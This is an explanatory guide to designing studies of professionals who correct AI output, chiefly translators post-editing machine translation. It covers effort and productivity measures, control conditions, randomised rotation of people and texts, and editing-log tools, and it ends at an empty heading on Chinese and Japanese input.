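# Evaluating AI output with professional users: study design, editing logs and productivity measures

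## What is measured when a professional corrects AI output

To evaluate AI output with professional users, researchers study what happens when professionals start from a machine's draft. For example, a translator corrects a machine translation, a programmer repairs generated code, or a clinician edits an automatic summary of a consultation. Researchers record this work and compare it with the same kind of work done another way, usually without the AI, to learn how much effort the AI saves and whether the result is as good.

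Most of the methods come from research on translators, who have corrected machine output for longer than other professionals. They call the task post-editing, which O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, describes as finding and revising errors in machine translation output. The term has since spread beyond translation. *Time Is Effort* (2025) studies the time people need to correct the output of grammar-checking tools, and draws on the translation research for its account of effort.

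To test how thoroughly professional translators check machine output, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted an error in a Dutch translation of an English medical abstract. One English sentence begins "No significant differences were found", but the Dutch version lacks the word *geen* ("no"), so it means that significant differences were found. Correcting the error takes five keystrokes (four letters and a space).

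Most of the work of correcting a machine translation happens before and after the typing. In *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone break the correction of a segment into steps. A segment is the unit of text that the editing program shows separately, usually a sentence. The translator reads the source and the machine version, notices a problem by comparing them, and decides whether to accept, revise or rewrite. The translator then searches for a solution, types it, checks the result, and either moves on or revises again.

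A researcher can observe this process only indirectly. The editing program can record when the translator opened and left the segment, and the time of every keystroke. During pauses in typing, the translator may be reading, weighing two terms, consulting a dictionary or answering the phone. Afterwards, the researcher can compare the corrected text with the machine's version and ask the translator how good the draft was. For the missing *geen*, the log would show a pause, five keystrokes and another pause, much as it would if the translator had added a short word for style.

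### Temporal, technical and cognitive effort

Krings, in *Repairing Texts*, divided post-editing effort into three kinds, and later researchers have largely kept the division. Temporal effort is the time a person spends on the work. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text by typing, deleting, cutting and pasting. Cognitive effort is the mental work of reading, judging and deciding. Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, uses Krings's wording to describe it as the "type and extent" of the cognitive processes that take place.

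The experiments behind this division were done for the 1994 thesis on which *Repairing Texts* is based. Post-editors corrected the output of two systems, SYSTRAN and METAL, in pencil on printed pages, and in many of the experiments they thought aloud as they worked, according to Kittredge's (2002) review of the book. O'Brien calls the set-up naive, though unavoidably so at that date, and says the book is important because it argues that time is only one of three things to measure.

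Krings held that temporal effort results from technical and cognitive effort combined. Researchers need more than a stopwatch to separate the two, because the same minute may contain steady typing or one long hesitation. Moorkens, in *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing*, lists the usual measures: words per second for temporal effort, a count or rate of edits for technical effort, and thinking aloud, pauses or eye tracking for cognitive effort. *DivEMT* (2022), which had professionals translate the same source sentences into several languages, combined seconds per source word with an edit rate and a questionnaire. Nunes Vieira points out that no direct measure of cognitive effort exists, so researchers infer it from signs such as how long the eyes rest on a word or a person's rating on a nine-point scale of mental effort.

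The measures often move together, but not always. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that post-editing took 63% less time than translating from scratch, with 59% fewer keystrokes and a 63% lower frequency of pauses, and produced translations of similar quality. However, the average pause was 12% longer. The remaining decisions may have been harder, or less typing may have meant fewer of the short pauses that normally accompany it, which would raise the average without any decision becoming harder. The averages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

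Editing time can have even less to do with the number of edits. When three translators worked on the same 100 sentences for *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019), the correlation between the two was 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Editing time depended heavily on the translator. Three translators is a small sample, but *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* also describes the correlations among the three kinds of effort in earlier research as weak. Moorkens, however, found strong correlations between some measures in a study with over 70 recorded sessions. The number of times the eyes came to rest on a segment correlated very strongly with temporal effort, and the average length of those rests correlated strongly with technical effort. Segment length may explain part of any such agreement, since a long sentence gives a person more to look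 at and takes more time.

Companies tend to measure time alone, because it is easy to record and they pay for it. O'Brien gives two reasons to measure more than time. Heavy keyboard and mouse work can strain hands and wrists, and translators who produce text faster with a machine may still end the day more tired than if they had written it themselves.

### Productivity and quality

Productivity is output per unit of working time at a stated quality. In translation, output is usually a number of words or characters. Researchers often count these in the source text, whose length does not change when the editor revises the translation.

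The definition needs to mention quality. A translator who overlooks the missing *geen* finishes the abstract sooner than one who catches it, and looks more productive if only time is measured. Instructions matter for the same reason. The international standard for post-editing that O'Brien discusses distinguishes light post-editing, which aims at a "merely comprehensible" text, from full post-editing, which aims at something comparable to human translation. Words per hour measured under one instruction cannot be compared with words per hour measured under the other.

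An experiment by Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, shows how far speed and quality can diverge. Fifteen professionals produced Czech versions of the same eight English documents. For each document, an editor received the output of one of 13 machine translation systems, an existing human translation, or only the English. Seventeen other professionals then revised the results and marked errors by severity. Editors needed about 8.0 seconds per word for one system's output, compared with 6.0 seconds for translation from scratch. But the edited text from that system had an average error severity of 0.28 per sentence, the lowest of all, compared with 0.61 for the from-scratch translations. Editors may have used the extra two seconds per word to improve the text. Slow and careful editors may also have happened to receive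 more of that system's output, since each version of a document went to only one editor.

Studies that report both time and quality are easier to interpret because they show whether quality fell when the work got faster. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019) tested professional translation of financial texts and found substantial time savings with equal or slightly better quality.

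### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which an evaluator scores the AI's output, with no user involved. BLEU, a common score in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. A better score doesn't necessarily mean that the translator will finish the job faster.

Zouhar and colleagues tested this with systems whose BLEU scores ran from about 25 to 38. Editors made fewer changes to the output of better-scoring systems, but they were not consistently faster. Editing the lowest-scoring system's output took 5.1 seconds per word, compared with 8.0 seconds for the system in the example above, which scored 12 points higher. Across all the systems, a higher score was associated with very slightly longer editing, while among the top eight, each additional point was associated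 with about half a second less per word. Zouhar and colleagues warn against treating either slope as a rule. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment on older systems, some of them deliberately degraded, in which each additional point saved a steady 0.16 seconds per word.

There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between benchmark scores and productivity gains. A translator has to read the correct sentences as well as the faulty ones, and errors are harder to spot in smooth sentences than in clumsy ones. The gain also depends on what the person would have done without the AI, which benchmarks don't measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on how AI access affects people, states in its glossary that a high benchmark score does not imply that users of the model will do better on real tasks.

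Automatic scores can also fail to reflect the editor's contribution. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts. The corrected texts scored less than one point higher than the raw machine output on COMET, a scoring model trained on human judgements. Human annotators also marked the errors in a subset of the texts. By their marking, the average quality score rose from about 62 out of 100 for the raw output to 87 for one group's corrected texts and 78 for the other's.

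### Who does the correcting

Sixteen of the participants in that experiment were experts in natural language processing, the subject of the abstracts. The other four were practitioners, teachers or students of translation and linguistics. The subject experts rewrote more. On the weakest system's output, their edit rate was 24.4, against 10.6 for the translation group. They also missed fewer machine errors, 68 against 131, but damaged slightly more passages that had been correct, 33 against 26, a difference too small to rule out chance.

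These results are not enough to conclude that subject knowledge matters more than translation skill. Minder and colleagues had encouraged the experts to correct abstracts of their own papers, so the experts knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. Authorship is therefore a confounder, a difference between the groups other than the factor under study that could explain the result. The translation group also had only four people, so one person could strongly affect its results. All of the most severe errors in the corrected texts came from a single text corrected by one member of that group.

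The same caution applies to studies that recruit students or online crowd workers because they are cheaper and easier to find. Their results may even be the opposite of what experienced professionals would produce. *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-editing* reports a pilot with eight translators in which the less experienced made fewer errors when they corrected machine output than when they translated from scratch. The experienced translators made more errors when correcting machine output, perhaps because they had grown used to the machine's mistakes. Eight people cannot establish such a pattern, but if it holds, a study of beginners would show a quality gain that experienced professionals do not get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that participants from online panels tend to be more comfortable with technology, and with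 experiments, than the workforce they are meant to represent.

### The vocabulary of experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether machine drafts speed up the translation of medical abstracts. Each way of working in the study is a condition, such as correcting a draft or translating from scratch. The researcher compares the AI condition with a control condition, which might be translation from scratch or translation with the glossaries and stored earlier translations that many professionals use every day. The choice of control determines whether the study tests if correcting drafts is faster than translating unaided or faster than translating with those tools.

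If translators may pick their own condition, those who like machine translation will pick the machine drafts, and they may have been faster to begin with. Random assignment prevents this by letting chance decide which people, texts or single tasks go into each condition. Fast workers and easy texts are then equally likely to end up in either condition, although in a small study they may still be split unevenly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, chance decided for each programming task whether the developer could use AI. An experiment that uses random assignment in this way is called a randomised controlled trial. Trials of AI access are also called uplift studies, where uplift is the change in human performance, positive or negative, that access to AI causes.

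Any such study produces an estimate, which would have been slightly different with other participants or texts. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For the system that took 8.0 seconds per word, Zouhar and colleagues give a margin of 0.47 seconds either way, so the interval runs from about 7.5 to 8.5. The interval accounts only for chance variation. If slow editors did receive more of that system's output, the interval would be just as narrow but shifted too high.

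Three further terms describe how much a result can support.

- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a measure captures what the researcher wants to know about. Keystrokes are a good measure of typing and a poor one of mental effort, as the five keystrokes for *geen* illustrate.
- **Internal validity** is the degree to which the AI, and not some confounder, accounts for the difference between conditions. It suffers if people in the control condition quietly use a chatbot.
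- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, workplaces and AI systems.

A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking that a claim specifies the population and task, the AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period.

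External validity is the main difficulty with the translation evidence, because much of it comes from systems that translators no longer use. Lacruz and colleagues studied a single translator who corrected the output of a phrase-based system, a statistical method that builds translations from short word sequences. Neural networks later displaced that method, and Zouhar and colleagues doubted in 2021 that results from statistical systems would carry over to neural ones. More recently, *CHORUS* (2026) presents a tool for professional translators in which several language-model agents help to revise the text. The time savings in the older studies are therefore out of date. Their lessons about measurement are more likely to last, because a translator with a newer tool still has to read the draft, find the errors and decide what to do about them. The instruments still need to be checked against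 the new way of working, however, because if a translator asks an AI to rewrite a sentence, the keystroke count will include the typing of the request.

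## Choosing the comparison and assigning people and texts

The choice of control can nearly halve the time saving that a study reports. Suppose a translator needs 100 minutes to translate a text from scratch, 80 minutes with a searchable store of earlier translations, and 65 minutes with both the store and machine drafts. The saving is 35% if the study compares the 65 minutes with working from scratch, but 19% if it compares them with using the store alone. Both figures are correct, but an employer whose translators already use the store can expect only the smaller saving from adding machine drafts.

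### Possible controls

A researcher can use an empty page as the control to find out how correcting a draft differs from unaided work. Green, Heer and Manning made this comparison in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), with 48 translators working from English into Arabic, French or German. In the unaided condition, the translators saw an English sentence and an empty text box. They could consult dictionaries, but the researchers asked them not to use other machine help. Correcting a draft from Google Translate took less time and gave better translations in all three languages.

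Many translators, however, already work with a translation memory, which suggests earlier translations of the same or similar sentences, and a term base, which lists approved terms. If a company wants to know what adding AI would gain it, the control condition should include these tools. Läubli, Fishel and colleagues, in *Assessing Post-Editing Efficiency in a Realistic Translation Environment*, ran such a comparison in 2013 with marketing texts from the car industry. Six translation students, most of whom already translated for pay, had a translation memory with 176,957 entries in both conditions. In one condition, the program also filled the empty segments with machine translation. This reduced the estimated time per text by 17.4%, from 1,957 to 1,618 seconds.

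This is well below the 43% that Plitt and Masselot (2010) measured at the software company Autodesk in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*. They used only sentences for which the company's translation memory had no match of 75% or better, so their control was close to translation from scratch. Läubli and colleagues argue that much of the difference arises because the usual tools speed up the control condition. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different translators, texts and translation systems, so comparing them cannot show how much the control contributed.

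Other occupations raise the same problem. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run experiments on AI access. Some studies allowed the control group only basic internet search, while others provided different software or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so "without AI" can describe several ways of working. The interviewees wanted researchers to describe the tool or routine that the AI replaces.

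A company that already uses AI may need to compare two AI systems instead. For *DivEMT*, professionals translated from scratch and also corrected drafts from Google Translate and from mBART-50, an open-source translation model. Translators into Arabic processed 13.1 source words per minute from scratch, 16.3 with mBART-50 and 21.7 with Google Translate. Researchers can also compare two ways of using machine translation. *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared post-editing with an interactive form of machine translation.

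The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on software tasks with the current AI model and with its successor, at a cost of about $10,000 for 50 one-hour tasks. Everyone works with AI, so participants have less reason to hold tasks back. According to METR figures quoted in *Cyborg evals*, 30% to 50% of surveyed developers had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. However, this comparison does not show whether people work faster with either model than without AI. The essay also warns that AI companies train their models on tasks that are easy to check and commercially valuable. A researcher would tend to pick the same tasks, so the measured gain may exceed the gain in ordinary work.

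To test a single feature, the researcher keeps the AI's output the same and removes only that feature, as Sarti and colleagues did by including an editing condition without highlights. The screens should otherwise match, since a better-designed screen could account for the gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same layout with the AI functions switched off. To test whether the professional still adds anything, the researcher uses the AI working alone as the control.

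### Allowed, required and hidden AI use

The researcher must also decide whether people in the AI condition have to use the AI. Plitt and Masselot filled the text field with the machine's version to stop translators from starting from scratch. In the experiment by Green and colleagues, translators could delete the machine's version. A study that requires people to use the AI measures the effect of working with it, while a study that makes it optional measures the effect of having access to it, including the decision to ignore it.

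The effect of having access to AI can differ considerably from the effect of using it. Suppose AI saves 10 minutes on a one-hour task, but people with access use it on only 80% of their tasks. Access then saves 8 minutes on average. If people in the control condition secretly use AI on 30% of their tasks, they save 3 minutes on average, and the measured difference falls to 5 minutes. Dividing this by the difference in use, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, recovers the 10-minute saving from using AI. This works only if the researcher knows how often both groups used AI, and if the assignment affected their time in no other way. The result applies only to tasks on which the assignment changed whether people used AI.

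*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of assigned access first, with an estimate of the effect of actual use as a check. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested instead dropping control participants who used AI against the rules. But people probably turn to a chatbot when they find a task hard, so dropping those who did would leave mainly people who coped well unaided and make the AI look less useful than it is.

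Researchers use the term "contamination" for forbidden AI use in the control group. One of the practitioners contrasted it with a drug trial, in which patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. But anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Participants may also receive AI output without seeking it, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary results, and many word processors and code editors have built-in AI functions. An instruction not to use AI is therefore too vague. The researcher needs to list the products and functions that the control group may use, and check how they behave on the participants' own computers.

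The interviews yielded several ways to limit contamination: restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to AI use without penalty. Restricted laptops are the most reliable, but they prevent people from using their normal equipment. An amnesty doesn't disturb the work but depends on honesty, so it is worth combining with screen recordings or activity logs. *DivEMT* instructed its translators not to use outside machine translation and chose texts with no public translation to copy.

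AI can also influence the control group through colleagues. If half of a team corrects machine drafts while everyone saves finished sentences to a shared translation memory, the other half will soon receive matches that began as machine translation. The researcher can freeze the memory during the study or assign whole teams to a condition, though the second option requires many teams.

People working without AI may also change how hard they work if they know that others have it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, some may lose heart and others may try to prove they can keep up, so the bias can go in either direction. This bias is less likely when everybody works in both conditions.

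### Keeping the AI the same

Providers of commercial translation systems update them without notice. For this reason, *DivEMT* included mBART-50 alongside Google Translate, since others can run the same published model again. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse more requests after the team started designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

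If the AI only supplies a draft, the researcher can generate all the drafts once and show everybody the same ones. This is impossible with an assistant that answers each user's requests, so the provider has to keep one version available throughout the study. The instructions, filters and add-ons around the model also need to stay fixed, because changing any of them can alter the output. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, asks developers to state the exact model version they tested, and reports of productivity studies need the same information.

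A model update does the most damage when it reaches only some participants. If everyone in the AI condition gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with the control condition can remain fair, but the estimate then covers two versions of the model.

### The Migros Bank test

Läubli and colleagues ran a productivity test, published in 2019, in the offices of Migros Bank in Zurich. The bank's four in-house translators took part, two working from German into French and two into Italian. In the control condition, they worked as usual, with the bank's translation program, translation memory and term base, and could use any online service except machine translation. In the AI condition, the program also inserted a machine draft for each sentence that had no match of at least 80% in the translation memory.

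All the translators worked on the same four texts, spending 60 minutes on each. None had translated them before, and the researchers had kept the texts out of the translation systems' training data.

Because the translation memory supplied part of each translation, the researchers corrected the word counts. They first calculated the share of each text that the memory covered:

R = a + 0.9b + 0.8c

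Here *a* is the share of words in exact matches, *b* the share in matches of 90% to just under 100%, and *c* the share in matches of 80% to just under 90%. They then multiplied the number of words the translator produced by 1 − R. For the French version of text D, the three shares were 14.48%, 10.58% and 0.84%, so R was about 24.7%. A translator who produced 800 words of it in an hour got credit for about 603.

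The correction assumes that matches occur evenly throughout the text, which may be wrong if the translator stops halfway. It also gives almost no credit for matched words, although the translator still has to read them. For each text, the two translators working into the same language had the same correction, so it cannot change which of them was faster on that text. The correction can distort comparisons between texts, because French coverage ranged from about 9% for text B to 25% for text D.

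The table gives the corrected words per hour for all 16 sessions. Bold figures are for sessions with machine drafts.

| Translator | Text A (first) | Text B (second) | Text C (third) | Text D (fourth) | Average without drafts | Average with drafts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 520 | 631 | **910** | **603** | 576 | 756 | +31% |
| French 2 | **987** | **1,237** | 683 | 505 | 594 | 1,112 | +87% |
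| Italian 1 | 389 | 399 | **648** | **393** | 394 | 521 | +32% |
| Italian 2 | **401** | **536** | 553 | 470 | 511 | 469 | −8% |

In French, the four sessions with machine drafts averaged 934 words per hour and the four without averaged 585, a gain of 60%. Excluding the fastest session, which reached 1,237 words per hour on text B, lowers the average with drafts to 833 and the gain to 42%. Nothing suggests an error in that session, so there is no good reason to discard it. But the 60% is only a rough estimate, because one hour of one person's work affects it this much.

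The same improvement also gives a larger percentage when reported as a gain in speed than as a saving in time. If speed rises by a proportion *g*, the time per word falls by 1 − 1/(1 + g). The French gain of 60% in words per hour therefore means 37% less time, and the 43% saving at Autodesk corresponds to an average gain of 74% in speed.

The Italian averages were 495 words per hour with machine drafts and 453 without, a gain of 9%. But one translator was 32% faster with the drafts and the other was 8% slower.

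The researchers counterbalanced the conditions by rotating them across people and texts. In each language, one translator did texts A and B without machine drafts and texts C and D with them, while the other did the reverse. Because each person and each text appeared in both conditions, neither condition gets an unfair advantage if one translator is generally faster, one text is harder for everybody, or everybody tires towards the end.

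All four translators also took the texts in the same order, so nobody can separate the difficulty of text D from tiredness in the fourth session. Texts A and B were about funding and texts C and D about investing, so each translator changed topic and condition at the same time. On any single text, comparing the conditions also means comparing two people.

This leaves two explanations for the Italian results. Machine drafts may have slowed the second translator. Or they may have sped up both translators by about 42 words per hour, while both also worked about 85 words per hour faster in the second half of the test because the texts were easier or they had more practice. In that case, the first translator, who had machine drafts in the second half, would be 42 + 85 = 127 words per hour faster with them, and the second, who had them in the first half, would be 85 − 42 = 43 words per hour slower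 with them. These figures match the differences in the table to within a word per hour.

The French results are some evidence against a general effect of practice, because the same calculation for French implies that translation was about 169 words per hour slower in the second half. They don't settle the question, since a text may be easy to translate into Italian and hard to translate into French. Läubli and colleagues point to the second Italian translator's quality scores, which were 5.5 out of 6 for every text. Machine drafts may help less when a translator aims for the highest quality.

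The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by using more translators and giving them the texts in different orders. But the bank had no other in-house translators, and outsiders would not have known its subject matter as well.

### Rotating people, texts and order

Assigning texts poorly can produce an error larger than the effect of the AI. In the car-industry experiment by Läubli and colleagues, translators working without machine drafts took 16.0 and 18.8 seconds per word on two texts in full sentences, but 45.4 and 30.0 on two bulleted texts. With machine drafts, they took 16.2 and 14.5 seconds per word on the full sentences and 31.4 and 26.2 on the bullet points.

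If the researchers had supplied machine drafts only for the full sentences, the drafts would have appeared to cut the average time by 59%. If they had supplied them only for the bullet points, the drafts would have appeared to increase it by 66%. Measuring seconds per word does not prevent this error, because some texts take more time per word. The researchers prevented it by assigning texts at random, while ensuring that nobody translated a text twice, each text went through each condition three times, and each participant did two texts in each condition.

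Some studies assign each person to only one condition. In *Computer Assisted Translation with Neural Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing* (2020), six translators worked on the same 100 sentences. Three corrected ordinary machine translation, and three corrected output that another model had already tried to improve. The translators did not know which kind they had, which is only possible when everybody receives a draft. The second group took 26.3% less time. But if five of the translators had been equally fast and the sixth had taken twice as long, one group would have taken 25% less time without any difference between the drafts. Random assignment offers little protection against this with three people per group.

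Working habits can also distort a comparison between systems. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translation group in their study changed less than the subject experts because translators tend to follow established post-editing guidelines. If each group had received output from a different system, this difference in editing would have looked like a difference between the systems.

Plitt and Masselot had all 12 of their translators work in the same order, first translating without machine drafts and then correcting machine output. The translators used an editor that the researchers had built for the test, and they received simple instructions but no training. By the second phase they had had time to learn the editor, which would exaggerate the benefit of the drafts. They may also have been more tired, which would hide some of that benefit.

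Practice may matter little for experienced people in a simple editor, since Sarti and colleagues found that their professionals did not become much faster as the task went on. It is also unlikely to explain all of the gains at Autodesk, which ranged from 20% to 131% for the 11 translators in the final results. The order of the phases may have affected the finding that slower translators gained more. Someone who was unusually slow in the first phase would look like a slow translator, and would then appear to gain a lot by returning to their normal speed.

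The following rotation avoids tying the AI to particular people, texts or positions. Four people each work on four texts, two with AI and two without.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with AI | B, with AI | D, without | C, without |
| 2 | B, without | C, without | A, with AI | D, with AI |
| 3 | C, with AI | D, with AI | B, without | A, without |
| 4 | D, without | A, without | C, with AI | B, with AI |

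Each text appears once in each position and twice in each condition. In every position, two people work with AI and two without. Each text also follows each of the others exactly once, so no text always benefits from coming after the same one. The researcher should randomly assign the people to the person numbers and the texts to the letters. With eight people, the researcher can use the table twice and swap the conditions the second time. Every text then appears in every position both with and without AI.

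Even then, the table is suited to estimating an average effect. It cannot show whether a particular person gained, because each person works on different texts in the two conditions.

Giving each person different texts is better than having them do the same text twice, because people remember their earlier solutions. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* advises swapping programmers between tests for this reason. Some carry-over remains even when the texts differ. A translator who has learned the terms in one text about funding will be quicker with the next text on that subject, whichever condition comes first.

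Rotation balances carry-over only if the carry-over is about equally strong in both directions. For example, translators who have just corrected machine drafts may reuse the machine's phrasing when they next work unaided, while unaided work may have no comparable effect on later correction. The results in the control condition would then benefit from the AI, but only for translators who started with it. Comparing them with translators who started without AI can reveal this effect if it is large. A break and a change of topic between conditions may reduce the effect, but the topics then need to be rotated too.

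*DivEMT* applies the same idea to three conditions and many more texts. Three professionals for each of six languages (Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese) worked on the same 112 short English documents. In the main phase, for each document, one translator in each language worked from scratch, one corrected a Google Translate draft and one corrected an mBART-50 draft. Each translator followed a different, partly random sequence of conditions. With so many documents, a single difficult one affects the results far less than it did at the bank.

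In all six languages, work was fastest with Google Translate and slowest from scratch, but the size of the gain varied widely. Translators into Dutch went from 13.6 to 28.7 source words per minute with Google Translate, while those into Vietnamese went from 10.2 to 13.0. Each language had its own three translators, so these differences could come from the people as well as the languages. The researchers chose to spend their budget on more documents instead of more translators, which makes the comparisons between conditions more reliable than those between languages. They did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

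Green and colleagues planned for differences in text difficulty by choosing two easy and two hard passages from Wikipedia, 27 sentences in all. Each translator worked on one easy and one hard passage with machine drafts and the other two without. The researchers randomized which passages came with drafts and which condition came first. With 16 translators per language, they could also compare individuals, and they list six of the 16 translators into German as faster on average without the drafts.

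### Practice, prior speed and pay

A practice session keeps people's first attempts with an unfamiliar tool out of the results. The translators for *DivEMT* began with five documents that the researchers excluded from the analysis. In Green and colleagues' experiment, the translators tried both conditions on example sentences until they felt ready.

The appropriate amount of practice depends on which users the study is about. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little benefit for a complete novice, but more for the same person after six months of learning about generative AI. The translators at Migros Bank had received four hours of training and had been correcting output from the tested systems for three months, so their results are a better guide to established use than to the first week with a new tool.

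Researchers can also use practice to measure how fast each person works. This is especially useful if each person will work in only one condition. Researchers can sort people into fast, average and slow groups and assign them at random within each group, so that one condition does not get most of the fast workers. Sarti and colleagues grouped their editors by speed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends grouping people by their expertise and their experience with AI, both measured before assignment. It also recommends using small balanced blocks within each group when a trial has fewer than 500 participants.

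Pay can affect how carefully people check a draft. Green and colleagues advertised a fixed price of 8.5 cents per source word, or about $52 for the whole job. Payment by the word rewards people for finishing quickly, and the quickest way to finish with a machine draft is to accept it unread. People who start from an empty page can't do this. Payment by the word may therefore increase the apparent time saving while reducing quality. Payment by the hour removes this incentive but gives people little reason to hurry in either condition.

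To predict results at work, it is usually best to use the professionals' normal arrangement in both conditions. Fixed sessions are another option. At Migros Bank, the researchers told the translators that an hour would probably not be enough for a whole text, so the translators had little to gain from rushing.

### Realism and control

The bank's translators used their own program, while Plitt and Masselot, Green and colleagues, and *DivEMT* all used simpler research editors. A simple editor makes it easier to time each sentence and to keep everything except the AI constant. *DivEMT* describes professionals' general unfamiliarity with its editor as an advantage, because nobody could benefit from long experience with it.

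But a simple editing tool can change how translators work. In the experiment by Green and colleagues, translators could not see the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it. Participants in the car-industry experiment could do both, and they made extensive use of this to revise the text as a whole. The medium can even reverse a result. Green and colleagues report that Krings found post-editing took 7% less time than unaided translation on paper, but 20% more on a computer screen.

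It is less clear that simple editors always exaggerate the benefit of AI. The 17.4% saving in the car-industry experiment fits that view. But the French translators at Migros Bank also had their usual tools in the control condition, and they saved 37% of their time, not far below the 43% at Autodesk. The bank used neural machine translation, whereas the other two tests used older statistical systems, so better drafts may have made up for the stronger control. Settling the question would require the same translators to work under three conditions, starting from an empty page, using their usual tools, and using those tools plus AI. None of these experiments included all three.

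Texts can be realistic or artificial too. Plitt and Masselot used a special editor but drew a random sample from a whole year of their company's new content. *DivEMT* used general articles on mixed topics, so that no translator would need specialist knowledge. Its results are easier to compare across languages, but they are less useful to a bank or a software company that wants to predict results on its own documents.

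The usual tools and a representative sample of real work are better for deciding whether to adopt AI, because the professionals will never work from an empty page in a research editor. A simple editor is reasonable for comparing two models or studying how people correct a draft. Timing can still be precise in a realistic setup. In the car-industry experiment, Läubli and colleagues took times from screen recordings, so participants could work in a standard translation program without timing themselves.

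## Logging the work and computing editing time

Screen recordings give accurate times, but somebody has to watch every session. Most researchers instead use an editing log, a time-stamped record of what a person did in the editor. A program writes the log automatically, and the researcher can calculate editing time, keystrokes and pauses from it. The researcher has to decide which events to record before the first participant starts, because they can rarely reconstruct a missing event afterwards.

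### The events a log needs

| Event | What the researcher loses without it |
|---|---|
| Opening and leaving a segment | The time spent on each segment, including reading before the first keystroke and later visits |
| Key down and key up | Pauses in typing, and the difference between holding a key and hesitating before the next one |
| Paste | The difference between writing a sentence and inserting a ready-made one |
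| Undo | Changes that the person tried and then reversed |
| Accepted suggestion | Which words came from the AI and which from the person |
| Focus lost and regained | The difference between consulting a dictionary and sitting still |
| Submission | When the work ended and which version counts as finished |

The log should also contain the machine's original draft and the final text. The researcher can then replay the recorded events, starting from the draft, and check that they produce the final text. If they don't, the log is missing something.

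Some of these events are easy to misread even when the log contains them. Translog-II, a program for recording translators, stores a paste as an insertion, according to *Using Translog-II for Conducting Keylogging Experiments* (2026), so the researcher may have to recognise it by the length of the inserted text. Accepted suggestions in current AI tools cause more trouble, because one press of the Tab key can insert a whole sentence or a block of code. Unless the log labels these suggestions separately, the user can appear to have typed 40 words in an instant.

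Key-up times matter only for fine measurements, such as how often someone presses the next key before releasing the last one. Fluent typists often do this. Crotti, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Hylog*, logged two translators, who did it in 26% and 9% of the transitions between letters. A log with only key-down times doesn't show such differences, but it is good enough for measuring how many seconds a segment took.

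### Research loggers, plug-ins and page timers

Translog-II is free and runs on Windows. It has its own plain editor, where the researcher puts the source text in one window and, for post-editing, the machine's draft in the other. It can replay a session and, with an eye tracker connected, record eye movements. The researcher can also upload the log to a database that calculates the time and keystrokes for each word. It does this by working backwards from the final text and assigning every keystroke to the word it helped produce.

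This works well for insertions, but when a translator deletes several words at once, the software assigns the whole deletion to the first word. Figures for single words are therefore least reliable where the translator rewrote most. The guide recommends checking long deletions by hand.

Translog-II cannot record what people do outside its own window. Inputlog runs in the background and records typing, mouse use and speech input in any Windows program, as well as switches between programs, so participants can write in Microsoft Word and look things up in a browser as usual.

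Qualitivity is a free plug-in for Trados Studio, a commercial program that professional translators often use. Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues used it in *Demonstration of a Neural Machine Translation System with Online Learning for Translators* (2019) to log keystrokes and time per segment while their translation system learned from each correction. The plug-in keeps the setting realistic, but it records changes to the text, including some that Trados Studio makes automatically. A researcher who counts every change as typing will overestimate technical effort.

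Qualitivity also doesn't record where on the screen a word appeared. *Trados-to-Translog-II* (Yamada, Mizowaki and colleagues, 2022) describes how to combine Qualitivity's log with data from an eye tracker. The two programs have separate clocks, so the same keystroke can have different times in each log. Software compares the sequences of keystrokes in both logs, finds the offset between the clocks and corrects for it.

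A page timer is the simplest option. Survey tools such as Qualtrics can record how long a page stayed open, so a researcher who puts one sentence on each page gets a time for every sentence. Participants need only a browser, and the timer collects no private typing. But it records only the total time per page, so it can't separate work from breaks. Page timers are suitable for comparing average times over many short items, but finding out why one condition took longer requires a fuller log.

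### Chinese and Japanese input

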